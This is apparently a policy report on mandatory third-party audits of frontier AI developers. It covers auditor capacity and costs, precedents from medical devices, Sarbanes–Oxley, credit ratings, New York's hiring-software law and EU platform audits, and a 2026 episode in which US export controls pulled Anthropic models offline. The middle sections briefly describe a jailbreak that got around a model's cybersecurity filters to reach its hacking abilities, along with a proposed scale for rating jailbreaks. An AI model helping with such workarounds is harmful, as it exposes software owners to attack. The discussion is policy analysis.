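More ambitious laws could use up the teams' time even if they didn't require an audit before each release. Irwin reports that a Massachusetts bill, the Mass Wins Act, would require a yearly compliance audit and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risks roughly every four months. The table applies that schedule and the FRONTIER Act's schedule for very large developers to the six companies.

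| Requirement | Team-weeks a year | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week audit before each of 30 releases | 180 | 94% |
| One 12-week company audit a year | 72 | 38% |
| Massachusetts: one 12-week audit and three six-week evaluations | 180 | 94% |
| FRONTIER Act: one 12-week audit and two 12-week assessments | 216 | 113% |

The four teams couldn't do all the work the FRONTIER Act would require. But the bill doesn't make developers wait for an audit report before releasing a model, so a late report wouldn't legally delay a release. A shortage of auditors delays models only if the law, or a cautious company's lawyers, require the audit to be finished before release.

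How fast demand for audits grows also depends on whether the law covers companies or models. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, counts roughly five frontier labs, and that number changes slowly, but the number of models can rise much faster. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026) warns that as models become more powerful, the European Commission could be "inundated" with models above the EU's computing threshold. If the law covered companies, a lab that doubled its number of releases would give its auditor more to examine but would not need a second audit.

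### When the auditor runs out of time

Voluntary testers are already short of time, though this hasn't led to long queues. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers now get days with a new model instead of weeks. They often share a single connection with other testers and quickly reach its usage limits. Because the developer decides when to launch, the lack of time makes the tests shallower but doesn't delay the model.

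A law could produce the same result by setting a deadline. Under a plan OpenAI published in June 2026, CAISI would have to evaluate each frontier model before release, but the developer could release the model anyway if CAISI missed the deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity. In the example with 30 releases, a 60-day deadline would often expire before an auditor had started. The public would get new models sooner, but many would be unaudited.

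Government could fill some of the gap while private auditors trained more staff. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that official assessments might be quicker to set up than a new private industry because there are so few labs. Irwin reports that Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer are working on a bill under which the government would do some assessments until there are enough IVOs. But the government would be recruiting from the same pool of people as private auditors. Stein and colleagues thought a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees for the work, many times the number METR employs.

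Auditors could also start earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, wrote on X that a badly behaved model could do harm during training or internal tests, so release is "no longer the important barrier". If auditors did most of their work during training, the audit would take just as many team-weeks but delay release less.

### The backlog in medical devices

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which took full effect in May 2021, is the closest real example of a certification bottleneck. It set stricter requirements for products such as heart valves and insulin pumps. Manufacturers had until May 2024 to replace certificates issued under the old rules, and the notified bodies that issue certificates also had to requalify.

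When the European Commission proposed an extension in January 2023, 36 notified bodies had qualified. By October 2022, they had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates, or about one for every four. In a 2022 survey by MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, certification took 13 to 18 months on average. More than half of the responding companies planned to withdraw some products.

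The survey is weaker evidence on withdrawals than on waiting times, because it recorded companies' plans, and those that wanted more time had a reason to exaggerate them. Manufacturers were also partly responsible for the backlog. The Commission said many had not prepared well enough for the new requirements.

In March 2023 the EU extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for the rest. Manufacturers that met certain conditions could keep selling products under their old certificates in the meantime.

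This shows that a shortage of assessors can seriously obstruct a law that requires a certificate for each product, and that legislators may relax it when useful products are about to be withdrawn from sale. However, an extension helps only products already on sale. A new AI model has no old certificate to extend, so its developer could have to wait for an audit unless the law allowed a provisional release.

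The comparison applies much less to the Illinois act. Notified bodies had to deal with thousands of applications and could keep a product off the market, whereas the Illinois auditors will examine a handful of companies and can't stop a sale.

### Notified bodies under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act will add to this bottleneck. AI-based medical devices that need a certificate must go through the medical-device procedure, so the notified bodies working through the backlog will have to assess the AI as well.

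Preparations for the AI Act ran late. The Commission had asked Europe's standards organizations to write the technical standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Member states had until August 2025 to name the authorities that approve notified bodies, and many of them were late too. A notified body can't be approved until its country has named such an authority. When the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules in November 2025, it cited both the missing standards and the slow progress in member states.

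Late standards make notified bodies' work harder. The delay also risked sending more companies to notified bodies when few bodies could be ready, because a provider of a biometric system can't assess itself without official standards to apply.

Unclear definitions make demand for audits hard to predict. Slaughter and May says official guidance still doesn't settle where one AI system ends and another begins. A company that sells cameras, face-matching software and an alert system as a package might need one assessment or several.

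Soder and Oueslati (2025), in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, proposed making outside assessment the default for general-purpose models but letting a developer go without it if a four-week search found no qualified assessor. The EU's voluntary code has a similar exception. These exceptions keep a shortage of assessors from holding up models, but developers have little reason to help the supply grow if a shortage excuses them.

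### What yearly audits cost public companies

Frontier AI audits are too new for good cost data. The best long-running evidence comes from section 404 of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The section requires managers of US public companies to assess the controls that keep their accounts accurate. Larger companies must also have an outside auditor check those controls each year. As in the Illinois audit, the auditor examines a company's own procedures and can't order it to stop selling anything.

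The first audits cost more than officials had expected. In 2007 regulators let auditors concentrate on the biggest risks. A 2009 study by the Securities and Exchange Commission found that the average cost of complying with section 404, including the company's own work, fell from $2.87 million to $2.33 million a year after this change.

Smaller companies spend less in total but more relative to their size. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported in 2025 that when companies first became subject to the outside check, their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 percent. Congress permanently exempted the smallest public companies from it in 2010.

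The evidence is mixed on whether the benefits justify the cost. Peter Iliev's *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010) compared companies on either side of a size threshold. Those that had to comply reported their earnings more cautiously, as Congress intended, but compliance reduced the market value of small companies overall. Iliev studied the early years, when costs were highest.

*Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) estimates that small companies exempt from outside audits of their internal controls saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. It also estimates that some of these companies' failure to disclose and fix weak controls reduced earnings by $719 million. The GAO found in 2013 that exempt companies had to correct their published accounts more often than companies whose controls were audited. That doesn't prove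 the audits were responsible, since exempt companies were also smaller.

A $2.33 million audit would cost a developer with $500 million in revenue about 0.5 percent of its annual revenue, which is noticeable but unlikely to drive the company out of the market. The same audit would cost nearly 12 percent of annual revenue for a start-up that spends heavily but earns only $20 million a year.

### Estimates for AI audits

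NetChoice says the Illinois audits would impose a heavy burden, while Soder and Oueslati say the cost of assessments would be "minimal" for developers that spend millions or billions on training. Neither gives an estimate. Soder and Oueslati also point out that if nobody checks the underlying model, thousands of small businesses that build products on it may each have to do some checking, which could cost far more in total.

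In 2021 the European Commission estimated that bringing a typical high-risk AI system worth about €170,000 into line with the AI Act would cost €6,000 to €7,000, plus another €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. These forecasts were made years before the rules were due to apply, and they are a poor guide to the cost of auditing a company that trains frontier models.

METR's work at Anthropic gives a rough low estimate of the cost of an audit. Two and a half full-time staff working for 11 weeks, all paid METR's top advertised salary, would cost about $270,000. This excludes office and computing costs, and Anthropic gave METR free use of its models. A team of ten working for 12 weeks at the same rate would cost about $1.2 million in salaries.

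Technical tests could easily cost more than the staff. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder cybersecurity test would need unpublished software flaws. Each can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Buying 20 of these flaws for a test would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran it, and the developer would have to fix or responsibly disclose them afterwards.

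A thorough compliance audit might therefore cost a few million dollars a year, though this is only a reasonable guess. Evaluators who work inside a company all year would cost much more.

### What a week of delay costs

Waiting for an audit would cost a leading developer far more than the audit itself. In Hyperdimensional, Ball argues that developers recoup a significant share of a frontier model's training cost in the first few months after its release. Then competitors catch up and profit margins shrink, so "every week of delay" takes away some of the most valuable sales. Ball disclosed that he was about to join OpenAI when he wrote this, but his argument doesn't depend on his job.

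Anthropic's revenue of $65 billion a year is $1.25 billion a week. If a new model would add 10 percent to that, each week of delay would cost Anthropic $125 million, more than 50 times the average annual cost of complying with section 404. The 16-week delay in the queue example would cost $2 billion.

The true loss could be smaller. If every American developer had to wait equally long, each might hold its lead for as long as before, but starting later. If customers bought a rival's model instead, the rival would gain much of what Anthropic lost. But lost revenue doesn't include some of the harm to users, who would have to wait for a model that might help them find a drug or repair insecure software.

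Delay can also make people less safe. Ball says developers learn how to improve a model's safeguards by watching how large numbers of people use it, and cyber defenders can't benefit from a model until they have access to it. This is a good argument for giving some users early access, but a weaker one when the model could do irreversible harm on the first day.

Releasing a dangerous model too early could cost much more than any of these delays. A 16-week wait that cost society $2 billion would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by more than 0.2 percentage points. Nobody can reliably measure such a small change in risk, so people who disagree about AI risk will reach different answers from the same calculation. But a developer shouldn't decide alone whether to wait, because it would bear most of the cost of waiting and only a small part of the cost of a disaster.

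Whether a delay is worthwhile also depends on what happens during it. If auditors spend six weeks testing a model and the developer fixes the problems they find, the public gets a safer model. Ten weeks in a queue does nothing to improve the model's safety, and the developer's own staff may be using it the whole time.

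## How the US government came to control model releases in 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic shut off two models because of a government order, and OpenAI limited the launch of a third at the government's request. The United States has never come closer to licensing AI models. Officials relied on a voluntary testing program and a 2018 export law, not on an audit law. Illinois had not yet enacted its audit requirement, and the federal audit proposal was only a discussion draft.

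### Mythos and the order that Trump postponed

On April 7, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and held it back from general release, according to NTD's *Trump Postpones Executive Order on AI* (2026). The company had warned that the model was very good at hacking. Defenders could use the same skill to find and fix flaws, so it mattered a great deal who got the model first.

The president's advisers disagreed about how to respond. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said on May 6 that future models might reach the public only after "they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", which would have been licensing (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). The Daily Signal's *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats* reports that some officials wanted to require reviews only of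 companies seeking government contracts. A developer could then have avoided review by giving up federal business.

The draft order that companies saw later in May asked developers to submit certain frontier models at least 90 days before release, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). CyberScoop reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the Treasury and other agencies would have tested the models. Lawfare describes the process as voluntary, though 90 days is a long time when developers are competing so closely.

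Trump called off the signing on May 21, about three hours before the ceremony, while some executives were already flying to Washington. He said the order "could have been a blocker", according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026). SiliconANGLE, citing Politico, says Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks had opposed the draft, while OpenAI supported it. Government testing continued because leading models already went through voluntary tests at CAISI, as Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) points out.

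### Executive Order 14409 and its narrow disclaimer

On June 2, Trump signed a narrower order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for the models with the strongest hacking abilities. The NSA's director uses classified tests to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies.

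If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer and officials would choose these partners together. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model before everyone else does.

Section 3(c) rules out reading the section as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This gives developers limited protection because it restricts only what agencies can do under that section, while section 5 preserves every power they already had under other laws. Section 5 also prevents companies from suing to enforce the order. A department could therefore still demand a license under another law, and one did so ten days later.

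The White House stressed the voluntary aspects of the order. In a post that Fortune (2026) quotes, it denied "conducting oversight of all new models" and said such overreach would chill free speech and innovation. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute called the order a step in the right direction but worried that parts of it were vague.

### The export controls on Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for public use, including filters that blocked risky cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive work. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before launch and approved its deployment, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*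 (2026).

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's filters, and the government learned of their report. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required a license before any foreign person anywhere could access either model. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone.

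The Commerce Department often sends such letters privately to companies that export chips to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The department cited a power to control emerging technologies and another to keep goods from foreign military intelligence services.

According to Mayer Brown, the letter relied on two new legal claims: that an AI model is itself a controlled technology, and that using the model over the internet is an export. Commerce had published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, and the case was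 still pending when the controls ended.

### How serious was the danger?

Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, wrote that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might use the models. Officials said in FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to Mythos's full hacking abilities through Fable. They also accused Anthropic of not taking the problem seriously. A source close to Anthropic denied this and said the first call had contained no details, only a request to take Fable down within 90 minutes.

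If the officials were right about the workaround, it made sense to act fast. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Hundreds of millions of people could use Fable, and a spy could have posed as an ordinary user. Ball, who criticized how the government acted, wrote in Hyperdimensional that the government's security concerns were serious and legitimate.

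Anthropic described the workaround very differently. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the workaround essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that Fable wrote code to exploit a flaw in only one case. Eight other models could do the same, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. CAISI researchers tested the safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

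Anthropic's evidence is better than anything the government has published, though the company had an interest in getting its models back. A minor workaround could also be a sign that someone will find a worse one. Anthropic expects that someone eventually will, but says the same is true of every developer's models. It argued that if a narrow workaround were enough reason to withdraw a model, new releases would essentially stop across the industry.

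The shutdown also weakened the cyber capabilities of allies, who lost the models, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

### How the models came back, and how GPT-5.6 launched

On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick what standard he had applied. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), also asked whether the department had tested other models against that standard, what would get the restrictions lifted, and who would decide. They requested answers by June 26.

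That day, Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign staff and a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. He cited the company's promise to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", and reserved the right to change the restrictions, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after almost 19 days offline.

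Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. It promised government evaluators expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power to help with the tests. Lutnick said the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). He didn't publish a test that another developer could use to check whether its model was aligned in this sense.

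OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on June 26, the same day as Lutnick's second letter. At the government's request, OpenAI first released the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* described the partners as government-approved. Sam Altman called the limited launch "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone that day. The Center for American Progress quotes a July 8 Axios report that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

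These two releases came sooner than Ball had feared in June, when he thought the restrictions would probably last for months. The government cleared both companies' models within about two weeks, without publishing a standard.

### An unpublished framework and a voluntary accord

The administration reportedly finished the framework required by the June order in early August, but did not publish it. MLex (2026) reported that it was still facing criticism for this on September 10. Secrecy is easier to defend for the tests themselves, since details of what the NSA looks for could help attackers. But officials could, without revealing hacking techniques, publish how long a review takes, who can appeal and what happens to a company that declines to take part.

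The Center for American Progress worries that secret rules could allow favoritism. For example, a president could give the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the Democrats, and the public would have no sure way of finding out.

On September 29, six companies signed a public agreement at the White House: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, uses the title on the document Trump published, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It asks frontier developers to establish four layers of oversight:

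1. Internal controls monitor models' capabilities and behavior during training and use.
2. A separate internal team checks that those controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The third of the accord's four layers is a third-party audit, but none of the layers gives officials a say over releases. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it contains no penalties. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Amodei called the accord "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that companies were accepting responsibility (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

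As of early December, no federal law requires developers to ask permission before releasing a model. As recently as November, Amodei was asking Congress to create a power to block releases. California has started to build a system for audits but does not require them. In September, Governor Newsom approved a register of AI auditors and a revived SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organizations. The federal export controls ended without settling whether Commerce had the power to impose them, so a future secretary could try again.

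### Which steps amounted to licensing

The table applies the three questions about timing, consequences and standards to each step.

| Step | When the check came | What could follow a bad result | Who set the standard | Did release depend on officials? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May draft order | From 90 days before release | Unclear | Federal agencies | No, if review was voluntary |
| Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days before partners got the model | Nothing under the order | NSA decided which models were covered, but the order set no pass mark | No |
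| June export controls | After release | Loss of foreign users and, in practice, all users | Commerce, without published criteria | Yes, for the models' return |
| GPT-5.6 launch | Before general release | A longer wait | Officials, without published criteria | Not in law, but apparently in practice |
| August framework | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unknown |
| September accord | During training and use | A report to the board | The companies | No |

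The June controls at first resembled a recall, because Fable was already on the market. They then worked as a license, since Anthropic couldn't offer the model to foreigners again until Lutnick agreed. But they were much narrower than a general licensing regime, because they covered two models from one company for 18 days.

GPT-5.6 is a harder case because OpenAI had received no order and could lawfully have launched the model to everyone. The Center for American Progress argues that what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier was an implicit threat. OpenAI may also have shared the government's concerns or wanted its goodwill. OpenAI publicly described the limited launch as a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for future releases. But Altman's reaction suggests that OpenAI would not have chosen the delay on its own.

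Ball, the Center for American Progress and ARI all describe the events of June as de facto licensing, although they disagree about what should replace it. The term is a fair description of June and early July, because two leading developers needed officials' agreement before the public could use their best models, even though the program was formally voluntary, as the administration says. Whether the term still applies depends largely on the unpublished framework and on what officials would do to a company that ignored it.

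### Two lessons from one case

No American law required audits of frontier developers in June, so this case can't show whether mandatory audits would have reassured officials or given them another reason to intervene. It also involved only one administration and two companies. Anthropic was already in a bitter dispute with the Defense Department over military uses of its models, which might explain why it got an order and OpenAI only a request. But OpenAI had a Defense Department contract and also had to wait, so hostility to Anthropic is probably not the whole explanation.

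Ball draws the lesson that government improvises when nobody has agreed on standards in advance. Anthropic says governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. Just Security says Commerce may be left with only private, one-off orders unless the government considers broader safety rules.

The events only partly support this, because there was plenty of testing. Anthropic says the US government, UK AISI and several private organizations spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch. But they had no shared way to decide whether a jailbreak was serious enough to justify withdrawing a model.

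Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for rating jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. Anthropic's evidence suggests that the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same things. It might score higher on ease of use. If officials had adopted such a scale, they would at least have had to explain why the result justified a worldwide restriction.

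But a standard restrains officials only if they have to follow it. If the person close to Anthropic is right, the government had itself approved Fable and changed its mind three days after launch, so it would have had little trouble setting aside a private auditor's approval too.

The opposite lesson is that any official testing program, even a voluntary one, turns into a requirement for permission. When Trump signed the June order, Ball argued that it would really create a preapproval system, and Sacks had raised a similar fear in May. The timing supports them, since the export controls came only ten days after the disclaimer. FOX Business also reports that officials had told Anthropic its release would be the order's first test case.

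Anthropic had worked with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years before Commerce restricted any of its models. By June, models had become much better at hacking, and officials had found a law they thought they could use to restrict them. The testing program did not give officials that power. Lutnick could have sent the same letter under export law even if Trump had never signed the order.

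One lesson is that a voluntary program can become compulsory when the government has other ways to punish a company that refuses. Similarly, audits could become a form of licensing even under a law that expressly rules it out, because that provision would do little to restrain an official who relied on a different statute.

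## What became of earlier audit mandates

US financial regulators turned credit ratings, which are private opinions, into licenses without ordering anyone to get rated. This is the strongest precedent for critics of mandatory AI audits. Two newer mandates, on hiring software in New York City and on online platforms in the EU, require companies to undergo an audit, but so far a bad report has changed little.

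### How a credit rating became a license

A credit rating is a grade for how likely a borrower is to repay. The scale runs from AAA down to D, and everything from BBB– upward counts as "investment grade". When John Moody began rating railroad bonds in 1909, investors were free to ignore the grades.

*The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (Partnoy, 1999) describes how bank regulation came to rely on bond ratings. In 1931 the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, let banks value bonds rated BBB or higher at the price they had paid, but made them write down lower-rated ones. In 1936 the Comptroller barred banks from buying bonds that were mainly speculative and referred them to the rating manuals to identify those bonds. More than 1,000 of the roughly 2,000 publicly traded bonds did not qualify.

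The 1936 rule applied to banks and did not require companies to get their bonds rated. Agencies had previously rated bonds only after companies issued them, but companies now began getting ratings before the sale so that banks could buy, although no rule required them to wait. Missouri's bankers protested that the government was delegating its judgment to private firms. The Comptroller replied that bank directors were still responsible for their own investments, but banks kept turning away lower-rated bonds.

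From the mid-1970s, regulators wrote credit ratings into hundreds of rules on banks, brokers, insurers and pensions, and accepted ratings only from agencies that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) recognized. The economist Lawrence White told the Senate Banking Committee in 2009 that this reliance had given ratings "the force of law". At the end of 2000, the SEC recognized only three agencies.

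Partnoy calls the result "regulatory licenses", because what a legal rule allowed depended on a private firm's grade. Suppose a company wants to borrow $100 million. With a BBB– rating, it can sell its bonds to banks and pension funds at 5 percent interest. With BB+, one step lower, many of those buyers can't buy the bonds, and the company has to offer 6 percent. The better rating saves the company $1 million a year, so it is worth paying for even if it gives investors no new information. In 1991, two agencies downgraded $1.1 billion of Chrysler's debt, and the company's interest costs rose by $38 million a year.

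Partnoy argues that giving credit ratings legal weight also made rating agencies less careful. An agency that sells only information loses customers if its ratings are unreliable. Once a rating brings a legal benefit, companies will buy it even if it is unreliable, and the agency mainly has to keep its official recognition.

Another law professor, Claire Hill, disputed this theory in 2004 and thought the agencies did a good job of informing investors. Ratings did carry some information. Between 1900 and 1943, about 10 percent of bonds with Moody's top rating defaulted, compared with over 40 percent of those rated just below investment grade. A good rating worked as a de facto license to sell to the largest buyers, but a company with a poor rating could still legally sell "junk" bonds to anyone allowed to buy them.

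### The failure of 2008 and the attempt to undo it

In 2006 Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every day, and it later downgraded 83 percent of them. Many investors had trusted these ratings, and the law required some to use them. The securities collapsed with the mortgage market, and a government inquiry called the rating agencies "key enablers of the financial meltdown".

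The credit rating agencies were too lenient, whereas critics of AI audits usually fear that gatekeepers will block too much. Issuers paid for the ratings and could choose the agency. The Reason Foundation's *Unfinished Business* describes "ratings shopping", in which issuers played the agencies against one another to get lower standards. AI certification could fail in the same way if developers needed a certificate and could choose the verifier.

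In 2010, Congress tried to end regulators' dependence on credit ratings. Section 939A of the Dodd–Frank Act told federal agencies to replace the references to ratings in their rules. Partnoy (2017), in *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?*, gives bank regulators the most credit for doing so. Banks may still consult ratings, but they must consider other evidence and make the final decision themselves. The SEC also dropped a rule requiring 97 percent of a money market fund's securities to have a top short-term rating.

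Much of the reliance on credit ratings survived the Dodd–Frank Act. Some federal loans for highways and water projects still required investment-grade ratings from two agencies. The act didn't cover state law or international banking rules, and many investors had written ratings into their own policies. California's public pension fund increased its reliance in 2015 by accepting ratings from only three named agencies. From the day President Obama signed the act to January 2017, Moody's shares rose about 355 percent, three times as much as the S&P 500 index. Partnoy calls this dependence "sticky" and warns policymakers in other fields about relying on private firms' judgments.

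### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 covers employers that use certain software to screen job applicants or choose whom to promote. An independent auditor must check the software for bias every year, and the employer must post a summary online. The auditor compares how the software treats people of different sexes and races. If it selects 50 percent of men and 35 percent of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.7. Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination, but the city sets no minimum. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the software, although a rejected applicant might cite the figure in court.

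Employers also decide for themselves whether the law applies. The law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies that use the same software can therefore differ on whether the law covers it.

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes a search for the audits of 391 employers in the fall of 2023, a few months after the law took effect. For up to 30 minutes per employer, 155 Cornell University students searched the employer's website and its pages on two job sites, as a determined applicant might. The researchers then checked the students' findings and asked the employers to correct any mistakes. They ended up with 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the software. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, only 14 had posted an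 audit.

The missing reports don't prove that the other employers broke the law. An employer with no report might not use such software, might believe the law doesn't cover it, or might have posted the report where nobody could find it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell which explanation is right. Of the 26 employers that answered their emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One employer said it had chosen not to use such software for jobs in the city, a small sign that an audit requirement can keep a product out of a market even when nobody has to pass the audit.

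Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, which looked suspiciously good. In a companion study, auditors said that many tools do worse, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The clients probably did so because a discrimination case based on a bad report could cost far more than the city's fine of up to $1,500 a day for a violation. By November 2024, 16 months after the law took effect, Metaxa and colleagues (2025) could find only 116 public audits.

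New York City did little to enforce its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes a review by the state comptroller, who called enforcement "ineffective". City staff had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The comptroller's staff also found that 75 percent of their test calls to the city's hotline never reached the responsible department.

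Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city accepted ten of the state's 13 recommendations in full, including closer checks of published audits. The city refused to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, citing limited resources. Timko and Schmidt's firm sells bias audits, so it would gain from stricter enforcement.

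New York's law has not come close to becoming a licensing requirement. Frontier developers would find it harder to avoid the Illinois act in the way companies avoided New York's law, because the act defines who must comply by revenue and computing power, and a missing audit would be easy to notice among a handful of companies. But Illinois could repeat New York's other mistake if no official reads the reports carefully.

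### The EU's audits of online platforms

Almost every service audited under the EU's Digital Services Act has received a negative opinion. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports that 18 of the 19 services audited in 2024 received one, with Wikipedia the only exception. The 2025 audits covered 23 services, and 19 of the 21 that had published their reports when Compact made its count had negative opinions. Compact is a magazine of the accounting firm KPMG, which carries out some of these audits.

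The overall opinions sound worse than the findings behind them, because a single failed duty makes the whole opinion negative. Google (2025) complained about this after its auditor found that its services had complied with 94 percent of the duties examined, but still had to give every service a negative opinion. Across all platforms, the share of individual duties with a negative opinion fell from 11 percent in 2024 to 6 percent in 2025. According to KPMG, platforms most often failed to tell people promptly about decisions on content they had reported and how to challenge those decisions.

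The auditor recommends changes, and a platform can decline them if it explains why. If platforms had needed a positive opinion to operate, nearly all of them would have had to close.

Little can follow from a negative audit, as the case of Elon Musk's platform X shows. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, looked at the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are the DSA duties most like those in AI safety frameworks. Most auditors checked whether the platforms had the right procedures and paperwork. In the first year, only X's auditor, FTI Consulting, gave negative opinions on these duties. It found, for example, that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system and advertising contributed to the risks.

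X refused to carry out the recommendations, partly because the European Commission was already investigating it and might disagree with the auditor. It then replaced its auditor, FTI, with BDO. BDO gave no opinion on the duties that the Commission was investigating. It belongs to an industry group that advises auditors, in many cases, to withhold an opinion on a duty during such an investigation. The year before, auditors had given no opinion on four other services for the same reason. The public therefore learns little from these audits about the duties that most concern regulators.

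The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaking transparency rules, in a case it had opened before the first audits came out. KPMG counted 58 requests for information, leading to 15 investigations. Three of these had ended, two with binding promises from the company and one with the fine against X. Negative audit opinions may have helped officials in some of these cases, but there is no clear example of one leading to a penalty.

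TikTok withdrew a rewards program from the EU after failing to assess the program's risks before launch. The pressure came from the European Commission rather than an auditor, and TikTok was only required to do an assessment, not to pass one.

The audits have nevertheless grown. In 2025 the EU brought two voluntary codes, on hate speech and disinformation, into the act's framework, and auditors must now check whether platforms that signed them keep their promises. Compact notes that the act's reach has expanded substantially without legislators amending it. According to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, the Commission added ChatGPT to the list of very large search engines in August 2026, so OpenAI will face these audits too.

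Public pressure depends on people reading the reports, but few are likely to. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, described them as long, legalistic and hard to understand, and built an AI tool to search them.

### The audit clauses that American legislators dropped

Audit requirements for frontier AI have sometimes been scaled back before becoming law. California's SB 1047 would have required a yearly outside audit from 2026 and barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice.

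*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) proposed a "trust but verify" approach. It favored outside evaluation but didn't endorse any bill. The next month, California's legislators added audits starting in 2030 to SB 53, then removed them before passing it. SB 53 also left out an earlier bill's ban on risky releases.

Bommasani and colleagues noted in June 2025 that bills in both New York and Illinois included yearly third-party audits. Only Illinois later enacted an audit requirement. Its law omits SB 1047's bar on release and keeps the audits, the part least like a license.

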